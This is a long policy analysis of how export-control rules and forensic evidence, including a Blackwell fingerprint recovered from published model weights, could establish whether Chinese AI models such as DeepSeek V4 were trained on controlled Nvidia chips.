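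On 1 December two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, for 11 hours in private. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang said in his prepared statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The two statements are compatible, because the admission Meeks described does not name Megaspeed. It is also Meeks's summary of a private interview, so it warrants more caution than a transcript.

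The committees' Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks the company had made, or why it had stopped selling. Nvidia's files should contain most of this information, and Commerce investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. But sales records cannot show what a customer later did with the chips.

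Two days after the interview, Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statements. The chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "troubling reports" of diversion and of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and described the hearing as the start of a search for facts. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors.

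The best evidence of Blackwells in China came from loan documents. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes two borrowers with equipment at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. One firm borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and offered its hardware as security. Its filing gives the serial number of a GB300 rack, a cabinet holding 72 Blackwell chips. The other borrowed 90 million yuan, and its papers describe a GB200 server.

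Such documents are persuasive because the borrowers wrote them for lenders, who could seize the equipment, not for a chip investigation. The filings suggest that at least one Blackwell rack got in, although Jensen Huang had argued that the systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. With a serial number, an investigator can ask Nvidia who first bought the rack and then question each later owner.

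But the loan papers do not show how the rack reached Shanghai, or which models anyone trained on it. Running as efficiently as V3's training run, a single rack would need about five years to pre-train V4-Pro. An enforcer investigating DeepSeek would need similar documents for dozens of racks, and then evidence from the people who ran them.

The reported link between this network and DeepSeek is weaker still. The Information's *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips* cites three unnamed people for the claim in its headline. Even if they are right, a promise to supply chips doesn't show that any were delivered. The investments were also recent, so they are little evidence about a model that DeepSeek released in April.

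### Would a made-with rule have caught V4?

If China is a non-party and Blackwells are on the list of controlled chips, the main question under the chip-list version would be whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, and whether it did enough of the training on them to exceed any minimum. Until November 2026, the public evidence consisted mostly of the anonymous statements. Researchers then reported finding Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such evidence could strengthen the case considerably.

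The chip-list version might bar V4 even if DeepSeek never used a Blackwell. If DeepSeek trained V4 on the same H800s as V3, a rule that applied the list in force at the time of training would bar both models. V4 would be allowed only if it was trained on unlisted chips, which might include Huawei's, although US guidance treats those as a separate legal problem. DeepSeek's silence about its hardware would count against it only if the rule presumed that a large model from a non-party had used listed chips.

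Under the breach version, the enforcer would have to establish how DeepSeek got the chips, and no public evidence establishes this for V4. The rule would bar the model if it was trained on smuggled Blackwells. It would probably not bar the model if the chips were rented, because the clear restriction on renting came months after the release. If a Chinese-owned company held the chips abroad, the outcome would depend on when they were delivered and on whether the enforcer accepted that the law had been unclear. The rule could therefore bar one model and allow another that was trained identically.

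This follows from a rule that enforces the chip controls as they stand, though it may seem arbitrary. If the controls allow renting, a company that rents has not evaded them. A treaty could avoid much of the difficulty by counting unlicensed remote use as a breach from the start. The enforcer would then have less need to know which route a developer took, because all the likely routes would be unlawful without a licence.

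An enforcer could also rely on the location of the chips. A Blackwell cluster in Inner Mongolia would be strong evidence of a breach even if nobody could trace the shipments, because it would be lawful only under a licence, and the US government would know whether it had issued one. The official's statement to Reuters would be nearly sufficient if proved, but nobody outside the government can check it. The statement gives a type of chip, a place and a model, and its main omission is the amount of use.

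### Acting on intelligence that a government will not publish

Governments often have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. Naming an informant could endanger that person, and revealing how an agency tracked a shipment would help other smugglers avoid detection. A rule that accepted only public evidence would miss many of the most serious breaches.

American export controls already allow action on secret evidence. BIS can blacklist a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security, and it publishes only a short explanation. It can also send a seller an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, and stopped selling to the company voluntarily in June 2025. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters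 since January 2025.

A mistaken ban on a model would affect everyone who had built something on it, whereas a mistaken letter loses the seller some business and delays the customer, and BIS can withdraw it. A state would also be more tempted to misuse secret evidence to ban a model, since it could exclude a successful foreign competitor of its own AI companies.

Courts have put some limits on secret evidence in other fields. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company whose purchase of wind-farm projects the president had blocked. The government could withhold classified evidence, but it had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. That ruling would help DeepSeek little if the whole case against V4 were classified, and a foreign company without property in the United States might not even have the right to see unclassified evidence.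 The European Union's highest court was stricter in 2013, in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the Union had frozen. The authorities could withhold evidence from Kadi, but if they also withheld it from the judges, the judges had to decide the case without it.

The European approach seems better suited to a made-with rule. Under it, a state could withhold its sources from the public and from DeepSeek as long as an independent, security-cleared reviewer examined them. The state would still have to publish the substance of its conclusion, such as the type of chip, the approximate number, the place and the dates. DeepSeek could answer an allegation that it had run 2,000 Blackwells in Inner Mongolia from October to March by producing its records for those months, but it has no practical way to answer a claim that it used some Blackwells at some point.

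A treaty would add a difficulty because its members would have to trust one another's intelligence. Most of what governments know about chip smuggling probably comes from American agencies, and other members might suspect that the United States was protecting its own companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem. It uses its members' intelligence to decide what to ask and where to look, but relies on its own inspectors to test that intelligence.

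An AI agreement could treat the claim about Inner Mongolia in the same way, as grounds for requesting a visit. China, as a non-party, would have no duty to agree. But the members could decide in advance to presume a breach if a developer refused a specific, independently reviewed request. If DeepSeek refused, they could restrict V4 on that basis, without asking anyone to accept the intelligence on trust.

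## What published weights and code reveal about the chips

DeepSeek published V4's weights, so anyone can search them for traces of the chips without the company's help or secret intelligence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit group, did this in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. He found the hardware fingerprint of a Blackwell chip in six models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

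American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwells but had published no technical evidence. DePue's analysis is strong evidence about the type of chip that produced the models' starting weights and weaker evidence about the chips that trained the models. It doesn't show how the companies got access to the hardware.

### How a chip leaves a pattern in the starting weights

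A model's initial weights look random, but a formula calculates them from a starting number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same weights, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, the software most AI developers use, has a generator called Philox that produces these numbers.

The chip splits the job of filling the weights among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The seed determines each thread's own list of numbers. The first thread writes its first number into the first weight, the second thread writes its first into the second weight, and so on. When every thread has written one number, they write their second numbers into the next stretch of weights.

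The position of each number therefore depends on how many threads there are. Suppose the seed produces these lists:

- Thread A: 0.2, −0.7, 0.5
- Thread B: −0.4, 0.1, 0.8
- Thread C: 0.6, −0.2, −0.9
- Thread D: −0.1, 0.3, 0.7

A chip with three threads uses only A, B and C, while a chip with four uses them all. They fill the first eight weights as follows:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
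|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Four threads | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The two rows match on the first three weights and differ on all the rest. If a published model's last four weights are −0.69, 0.12, −0.2 and 0.28, anyone who knows the seed can tell that the chip had four threads and that training has barely changed those weights.

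Real chips have far more threads. For a large enough job, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, lists the resulting counts:

| Chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM (the server version), H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
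| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The first 270,336 numbers land in the same places on all of these chips, so only larger blocks of weights carry a fingerprint. Language models have some very large blocks, such as V3's vocabulary table, which has a row of 7,168 weights for each token. If a chip filled such a table in one operation, the first thread's second number would fall in row 38 on an H800, row 43 on a B200 and row 44 on a GB200.

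Training then overwrites most of the starting values. Vocabulary tables usually contain spare rows for tokens that never occur in the training text, and these rows can keep their starting values almost exactly. The other weights keep only a "weak but measurable relationship" to theirs, according to DePue.

### Searching for the seed

Developers don't normally publish their seeds, so DePue had to search for the seed and the thread count together. His software tried about 6 trillion combinations, working out the starting weights each would have produced and comparing them with the published ones. DePue then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights from the same model that he had left out of the search. A combination that had fitted the first set by luck should fail on the second.

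With 6 trillion attempts, some wrong combinations will match surprisingly well. DePue expresses the strength of a match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what unrelated numbers would typically give. For a simple correlation between predicted and published weights,

sigma ≈ correlation × √(number of weights compared)

A trace that training has nearly erased can still be convincing if it is measured over enough weights. A correlation of 0.005 is far too faint to see on a graph, but over 100 million weights it is a 50-sigma result.

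The best match expected from luck alone grows slowly with the number of attempts, roughly as the square root of twice that number's natural logarithm. For 6 trillion attempts, this gives about 7.7 sigma, close to the 8 in DePue's report. His strongest result for each of the six models is far higher, ranging from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest single test he reports reaches 20 sigma.

These figures rule out coincidence, but the method could still contain a mistake, or a different chip could happen to fill the weights in the same order. A match of 1,385 sigma makes neither possibility less likely than a match of 49 sigma does.

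### Testing the method on known models and real chips

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and its results matched the developers' statements every time. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra has the 152-core pattern, and Nvidia states in its documentation that it used GB200s for one phase of the model's training.

The 24 correct answers are encouraging, but a method that was wrong one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting them all right. The tests on actual chips are more persuasive. According to Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 with the seed he had recovered for V4-Flash, and compared the output with 469 rows of the published model. The B300 reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 were bit-for-bit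 identical. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, which has fewer surviving rows, a GB200 reproduced all 13.

Hundreds of rows, each with thousands of numbers, could not be identical by chance. The recovered seed and the 148-core layout for V4-Flash are therefore about as certain as this kind of evidence allows. V4-Pro has not had the same test on a physical chip, so the reading for that model is based on the statistical match and the method's record with other models.

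DePue also published selected rows and the scripts for five models, including V3. Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, points out that releasing code is not independent replication. The exact software matters too, because PyTorch does not guarantee the same numbers from the same seed across versions or types of hardware. Antipov wrote on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. An enforcer could confirm them fairly cheaply, since the weights are public and the test needs one rented chip of each type rather than a cluster.

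### Ruling out AMD

DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern. The MI300X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, has 304 processing units, and its owner can configure it to use only 148 or 152 of them. DePue confirmed that it then fills the weights in the same order as a Blackwell.

DePue told the two apart using a slight difference in how Nvidia and AMD chips round one of the calculations. The results are nearly always the same, but he found 377 values in V4-Flash for which they should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

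This excludes AMD for V4-Flash. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, including V4-Pro, presumably because too few of their starting values survive intact. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. That argument is a little weaker for the models with the 152-core pattern, including V4-Pro, because 152 units is exactly half the AMD chip and so a less odd setting than 148. But nobody has suggested that DeepSeek owns a large AMD cluster, and officials had named Blackwells months before DePue's analysis.

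The doubt also matters less for a made-with rule than it does technically. American rules restrict exports of the MI300X to China too, and if a treaty listed both chips, V4-Pro would have started on a listed chip either way.

### From initialization to training

Much of the press coverage treated the finding as proof of training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, for instance, described strong evidence that companies had used the chips to train the models. In his list of findings, DePue describes the six as reading "as Blackwell-trained", although he says more carefully in his summary that the fingerprint supports this inference without proving it.

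Generating V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion starting values takes less than a billionth of the arithmetic in its pre-training. A developer could in principle have generated these values on a Blackwell and done everything else on other chips, and the fingerprint would be the same.

It seems unlikely that a company would initialize a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. Engineers normally start a training run on the machines that will carry it out, and the software creates the starting weights there. In all 24 models with known hardware, the chips identified by the fingerprint matched those the developer disclosed using for training, which would be surprising if companies often switched chips after initialization. These developers chose to disclose their hardware, however, and may not be typical of those that don't. But a company trying to hide its use of Blackwells would hardly leave a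 Blackwell's pattern in a model it had trained on something else.

A company may also have innocent reasons for starting a training run on one kind of chip and continuing it on another. It might begin on a small rented cluster and then move the run, or change chips halfway through. Huawei says its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. This is compatible with DePue's result if training began on Nvidia's chips and later moved to Huawei's.

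The fingerprint shows nothing about the chips used in post-training either. R1 started from the weights of V3's base model, so any pattern in R1's weights comes from V3's first day of training, whatever chips DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning. The fingerprint also can't show which chips were used for the specialist models that helped train V4, because V4 contains none of their weights.

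New parts added to an old model are an exception. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot published six weeks before Kimi K3, has the Hopper pattern of the weights it was built on, but a small part matches a Blackwell chip, either the B200 or B300. A made-with rule with no minimum amount of computing would bar the whole model because of that part. Under a rule with a minimum, the enforcer would need to know how much computing Moonshot did on Blackwells after adding the part, which the fingerprint doesn't show.

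### Chips that look alike and differ in law

The method reveals only the number of cores, so it cannot distinguish between the H100, H800 and H200, which all have 132. The H800's slower links do not affect the pattern the method uses.

V3's weights can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or smuggled H100s, because both chips would leave the same fingerprint. An enforcer would most want to make that distinction, because DeepSeek could have bought H800s without a licence but not H100s. The fingerprint does confirm that DeepSeek started the model on a Hopper chip with 132 cores, as it claimed, which rules out A100s and Blackwells.

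The chips used for newer models will be harder to identify. DePue found the 132-core pattern in the latest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. These companies might have used H800s from 2023, H100s obtained without a licence, or H200s, which the US has allowed into China under licence since January 2026. A state that wanted to treat these three cases differently could not use the weights to tell which one applied. The weaker H20 should be easier to recognise, since it has only 78 cores.

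The fingerprint also cannot distinguish a Blackwell B200 from a B300, or a GB200 from a GB300, but US policy presumes denial of export licenses for all four, so an enforcer would not need to know which chip was used. The distinction could matter if Nvidia designed a slower Blackwell for the Chinese market with the same number of cores, as it did in the Hopper generation with the H800.

### What the fingerprint leaves open about access

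DePue writes that his findings do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the export rules. A Blackwell chip leaves the same pattern whether it runs in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), described how chips in the Malaysian state of Johor could be "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The remote-access rule came too late to affect V4.

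DeepSeek seems to have started its two V4 models on different equipment, since Flash has the 148-core pattern and Pro has the 152-core one. B200s and B300s usually come in servers with eight chips, while GB200s and GB300s usually come in large racks. A single smuggled shipment or rented cluster would therefore probably not account for both models. This could help an investigator decide what to look for, but it does not show which set of machines, if either, was in China.

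Fingerprints are more useful when combined with other evidence, as the Moonshot case shows. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Four months later DePue found the 152-core pattern in Kimi K3, which is what a GB300 would leave. A pattern of 132 or 148 cores would have counted against Kratsios's account. The match makes Kratsios's statement about the type of chip more credible, and perhaps the rest of it too, but the claim about Thailand still depends entirely on unpublished government intelligence.

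DePue's result also supports the official's statement to Reuters in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, but it has no bearing on the official's claim about Inner Mongolia. The official predicted that DeepSeek would try to remove signs of American chips before the release. If it did try, it missed the sign that DePue found.

### Estimating the number of chips

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells each model needed. This calculation does not use the fingerprint. It starts from the training compute, which for V4-Pro is about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and assumes that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for two to three months. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

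9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (0.35 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 million chip-hours

which is about 2,300 chips for two months or 1,600 for three. DePue's figures are somewhat higher:

| Model | Fewest Blackwells | Best estimate | Most Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
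| V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which fits the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But V3's run lasted 57 days, close to the length DePue assumes, and nobody outside the company knows how long V4's run took. If it took six months, DeepSeek needed well under a thousand chips for V4-Pro.

The wide ranges reflect this, and the central figures are not very stable either. Antipov reported about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five models, while the best estimates in DePue's table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250, presumably because he revised them. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the company trained each model on the type of chip that initialized it. An enforcer could use them to judge whether an alleged shipment was large enough to matter, but not to show that a developer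 had exceeded a minimum share of computing.

### Documentation, code and job advertisements

Before anyone could infer a model's training hardware from its weights, outsiders relied on what companies disclosed. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights, offers a template for model documentation with fields for the type of hardware, the hours used, the cloud provider and the region where the computers were located. These fields are optional and meant for estimating carbon emissions, but truthful answers would also give an enforcer most of what it needs to know about a training run.

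DePue's comparison of the four companies suggests that they name their chips when they could have bought them legally. Of the eleven models it covers, six have a Blackwell pattern and five have a Hopper one. It records a named chip for only three, all in the Hopper group: V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. In each case the developer named the H800, which had once been legal to buy.

The table lists no chip disclosure for any of the six Blackwell models. Non-disclosure alone is poor evidence of Blackwell use, though, because MiniMax and Ant Group did not name the chips for their Hopper models either.

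Published code can also hint at which chips a developer used. Gupta, Walker and Reddie used this kind of evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which argued that Tencent was running its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which needed no licence at the time, and that Chinese companies were also using restricted chips. Code is weaker evidence than a fingerprint because it shows which chips engineers prepared for, and those may be their customers' chips. V4's code and documentation, for example, suggest Hopper or something newer, but do not show which.

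Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes one in which Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. Yet the newest GLM model that DePue could examine has a Hopper fingerprint. Both can be true, since a company may use different chips for different models. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them.

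A model without a Blackwell fingerprint may still have been trained on Blackwell chips, because hardware traces can be missing and developers can remove them. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the model, which is consistent with the company's account but doesn't confirm it. The test for solvents in circuit boards has the same weakness. Both tests can detect that a controlled input was used, but not how much of it.

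The method also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company sells only through online access. If states enforced a made-with rule mainly through fingerprints, developers in non-parties would have a reason to stop publishing their weights.

### Which of the five facts the evidence establishes

| Fact | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | A 132-core Hopper; only DeepSeek's word that it was an H800 | Blackwell for Flash; very probably Blackwell for Pro |
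| Legal status | Not shown | Not shown |
| Link to this model | Shown for initialization, inferred for training | Shown for initialization, inferred for training |
| Amount of use | Not shown | Not shown |
| Identity of the item | Some help in tracing descendants | Some help in tracing descendants |

The fingerprint's main advantage over the other evidence is that it is linked to a particular model. Sales records, loan papers and intelligence reports concern a company's chips, and the company can always say it used them for something else. That claim is much harder to make when the pattern is in the model's weights.

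A model's seed may also help show that it derives from another model, because a descendant can inherit the original's surviving starting values. DePue noticed that Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with more post-training. A shared seed doesn't prove this by itself, since engineers can use one seed for several separate models.

Under the chip-list version of a made-with rule, the fingerprint would justify asking DeepSeek to account for V4-Flash, and probably for V4-Pro. The receiving state could presume that the chips that started a model also trained it, and let the developer rebut this with its logs. Without that presumption, the enforcer would have to prove how much of the training took place on Blackwells. Under the breach version, it would also need evidence from outside the weights showing where the chips were and who supplied them.

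## Two US rules on products of controlled chips and technology

Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States controls some foreign goods because of the technology used to make them. In 2025 BIS extended this approach to AI in two ways. In January it issued a control on the weights of very large models, including those that foreign companies had trained on controlled chips. In May it warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US controls, and that anyone who used them might also be breaching those controls.

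The January control resembled the chip-list version of a made-with rule, and the May warning resembles the breach version. Neither restricts imports of models.

### The foreign direct product rule

The US foreign direct product rule can apply export controls to goods that have never been in the United States and contain no American parts. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under US controls if it is the "direct product" of listed technology or software, as a chip designed with controlled American software would be. It can also be covered if it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. Testing machines can count as essential equipment, which makes the rule harder for a factory to avoid.

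For example, TSMC made the H800 for Nvidia in Taiwan, partly with equipment that derives from American technology. The chip is fast enough to be on the US list, so if the seller knows that it is bound for China, the rule brings a shipment from Taiwan to China under US law, even though the shipment never enters the United States. BIS can then require a licence.

This is already a made-with rule, since the finished chip contains none of the machines that made it. It applies one step earlier in the chain than a rule about models would. The rule for advanced chips also requires the product to be of a listed type, so using the covered tools is not enough on its own. A broader version applies when certain companies on the US trade blacklist take part in the transaction. The product can then be "any item", according to BIS's summary table, so even a harmless component would count if it came from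 a factory using the covered tools and went to one of those companies.

A sale that comes under the rule does not always need a licence. That depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The rule covers only "direct" products, so BIS has to write a new rule to cover a further step in the chain, as it did for model weights in January 2025.

### A control on the largest models

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was mostly about chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of capability. It expected models above the threshold to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security, such as developing biological weapons or running cyberattacks. It did not control models below the threshold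 because foreign companies already had them. BIS counted the operations used in pre-training and all later training, but not in data collection. In its worked example, training takes the usual six operations per weight for each piece of training data.

For weights made abroad, BIS treated the data centre as a factory, with the chips and servers as its essential equipment and the weights as its product. If a foreign company trained a large enough model on listed chips that were subject to US controls, the weights came under US controls too. This extended a chain that linked American technology to chipmaking machines, and those machines to chips.

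The control applied to the weights however the company had obtained the chips, whether under license or by smuggling. The rule set no minimum amount of training on listed chips. Further training on other chips did not release the weights from the control, which closed the loophole that R1's history suggests.

Unlike a made-with rule, the BIS rule was meant to keep dangerous models away from hostile governments and terrorists. BIS argued that weights made abroad with American technology were as risky as weights made in the United States. It used the compute threshold to identify dangerous models, and the chips gave the United States a legal basis for controlling foreign ones. This reasoning cannot justify a made-with rule, because such a rule applies to weak models as well as strong ones.

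### Training data written by other models

R1 was trained partly on text generated by R1-Zero. A BIS technical note set out when the computing used to generate such text counted toward a model's training total. If more than 10% of the model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, only the one with the largest training run counted, and the developer did not have to count any operation twice.

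Suppose a company trains a private model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spends another 10<sup>24</sup> having it write training text. The company then trains a second model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of them on that text. Both training runs are below the threshold, but the count for the second model is

3 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 10<sup>24</sup> + 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 1.11 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

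which is above it. If the company had published the first model's weights, the count would be only 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the text had accounted for 8% of the second model's training instead of a fifth, the count would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The note excluded text from the public web, so the OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training data would not have added OpenAI's computing to V3's total.

The 10% minimum is probably too high, however, for models that learn to reason from another model's examples. DeepSeek's training set for R1 contained about 800,000 examples. At 6,000 tokens each, that is about 4.8 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Yet examples produced with R1 taught a smaller model to reason far better than direct reinforcement learning did. A company could pass on much of a secret model's reasoning ability this way while staying far below the minimum.

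### V3, R1 and V4 under the control

None of DeepSeek's three models would have needed a licence:

| Condition for needing a licence | V3 | R1 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | No, about 1/30 of that | No, at most about 1/28 | No, about 1/10 |
| Trained abroad on listed chips | Yes, on H800s | Yes, on H800s | Very probably, on Blackwells |
| Weights not published | Only until 26 December 2024 | Only until 20 January 2025 | Only until 24 April 2026 |

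V4-Flash's training compute was about a fortieth of the threshold. The figure for R1 is an upper limit because it is calculated as if every chip-hour in the project, including those for R1-Zero, was as productive as V3's pre-training.

At the speed of V3's training run, the cluster of 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek disclosed would have needed about four and a half years to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

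The rule would not have covered R1 even if V3 had been large enough to be covered. BIS exempted models built on published weights unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the legal text gives 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a quarter of the threshold.) All the work on R1 after V3's base model took at most about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> allowed.

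If V4-Pro had been eleven times as large, DeepSeek would have needed a US licence to give Huawei the weights before release, even though both companies are Chinese and the model was made in China. The requirement would have applied to Huawei's early access to V4 if that access included a copy of the weights. BIS could hardly have enforced the requirement, and it would have ended on the day DeepSeek published the weights.

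### Why BIS left out published weights

BIS gave several reasons for the exemption. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups could use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, small companies could adapt them for purposes such as translation, and governments could examine them for dangers. Export law already excluded published information, partly to protect free speech. BIS said the government would keep watching for new risks.

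BIS also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best open model, because no one would have a reason to steal them. Each stronger open model would therefore have freed some closed models from the control. A Chinese developer could have loosened US export controls on American models by releasing a stronger open model.

These exemptions make sense in a control meant to stop weights from leaking, because anyone can already get published weights. They fit a made-with rule badly, because a company that trained a huge model on smuggled Blackwells could have escaped the control by publishing the weights. It would still have profited from the smuggling by selling access to the model and attracting investors. But BIS's argument about benefits applies to a made-with rule too, since a state that refuses a useful model loses its benefits however the developer got its chips.

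### Exports only, and never enforced

The control restricted exports of model weights, not imports, so it did not stop anyone in the United States from downloading and running a foreign model. BIS would normally have refused exports of weights to most of the world and approved them to 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Those partners are the countries most likely to join an American-led agreement on chips, and under a made-with rule they would be the ones blocking models. The control placed no new restrictions on online access, so a customer abroad could have used a controlled model as long as the weights stayed where they were.

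Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the whole framework and had told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to the legal alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. It did not formally rescind the framework until the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The control on weights is therefore no longer in force, and it is unknown whether foreign developers would have obeyed it.

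### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On the day it announced the withdrawal, BIS also issued guidance on Chinese AI chips. The best known are the Ascends designed by Huawei, which the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2019. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it covers any chip a Chinese company designed that exceeds the US performance limits, wherever it was made.

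BIS reasoned as follows:

1. The designer probably used American software or technology, or the factory probably used equipment that derives from American technology. The chip then comes under US controls through the foreign direct product rule.
2. If so, the designer probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of a blacklisted company could create a further licence requirement.
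3. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke US law in making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10, an older part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use an item while knowing that a breach has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

A company that trains a model on Ascends may therefore be breaking US law, even if it is not American and bought the chips openly in China. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the guidance amounts to a ban for Americans and foreigners alike, and that none of the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips applies. BIS said only that it would not pursue people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

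The announcement that accompanied the guidance at first went further, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them, which matches the guidance's more cautious wording, but it did not change the legal argument.

On 21 May 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational company with a data centre in Shanghai therefore risked American penalties if it used Ascend chips and Chinese penalties if it refused to use them because of the guidance. A made-with rule could put companies in the same position if China treated complying with it as carrying out a sanction.

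### Knowledge and presumption

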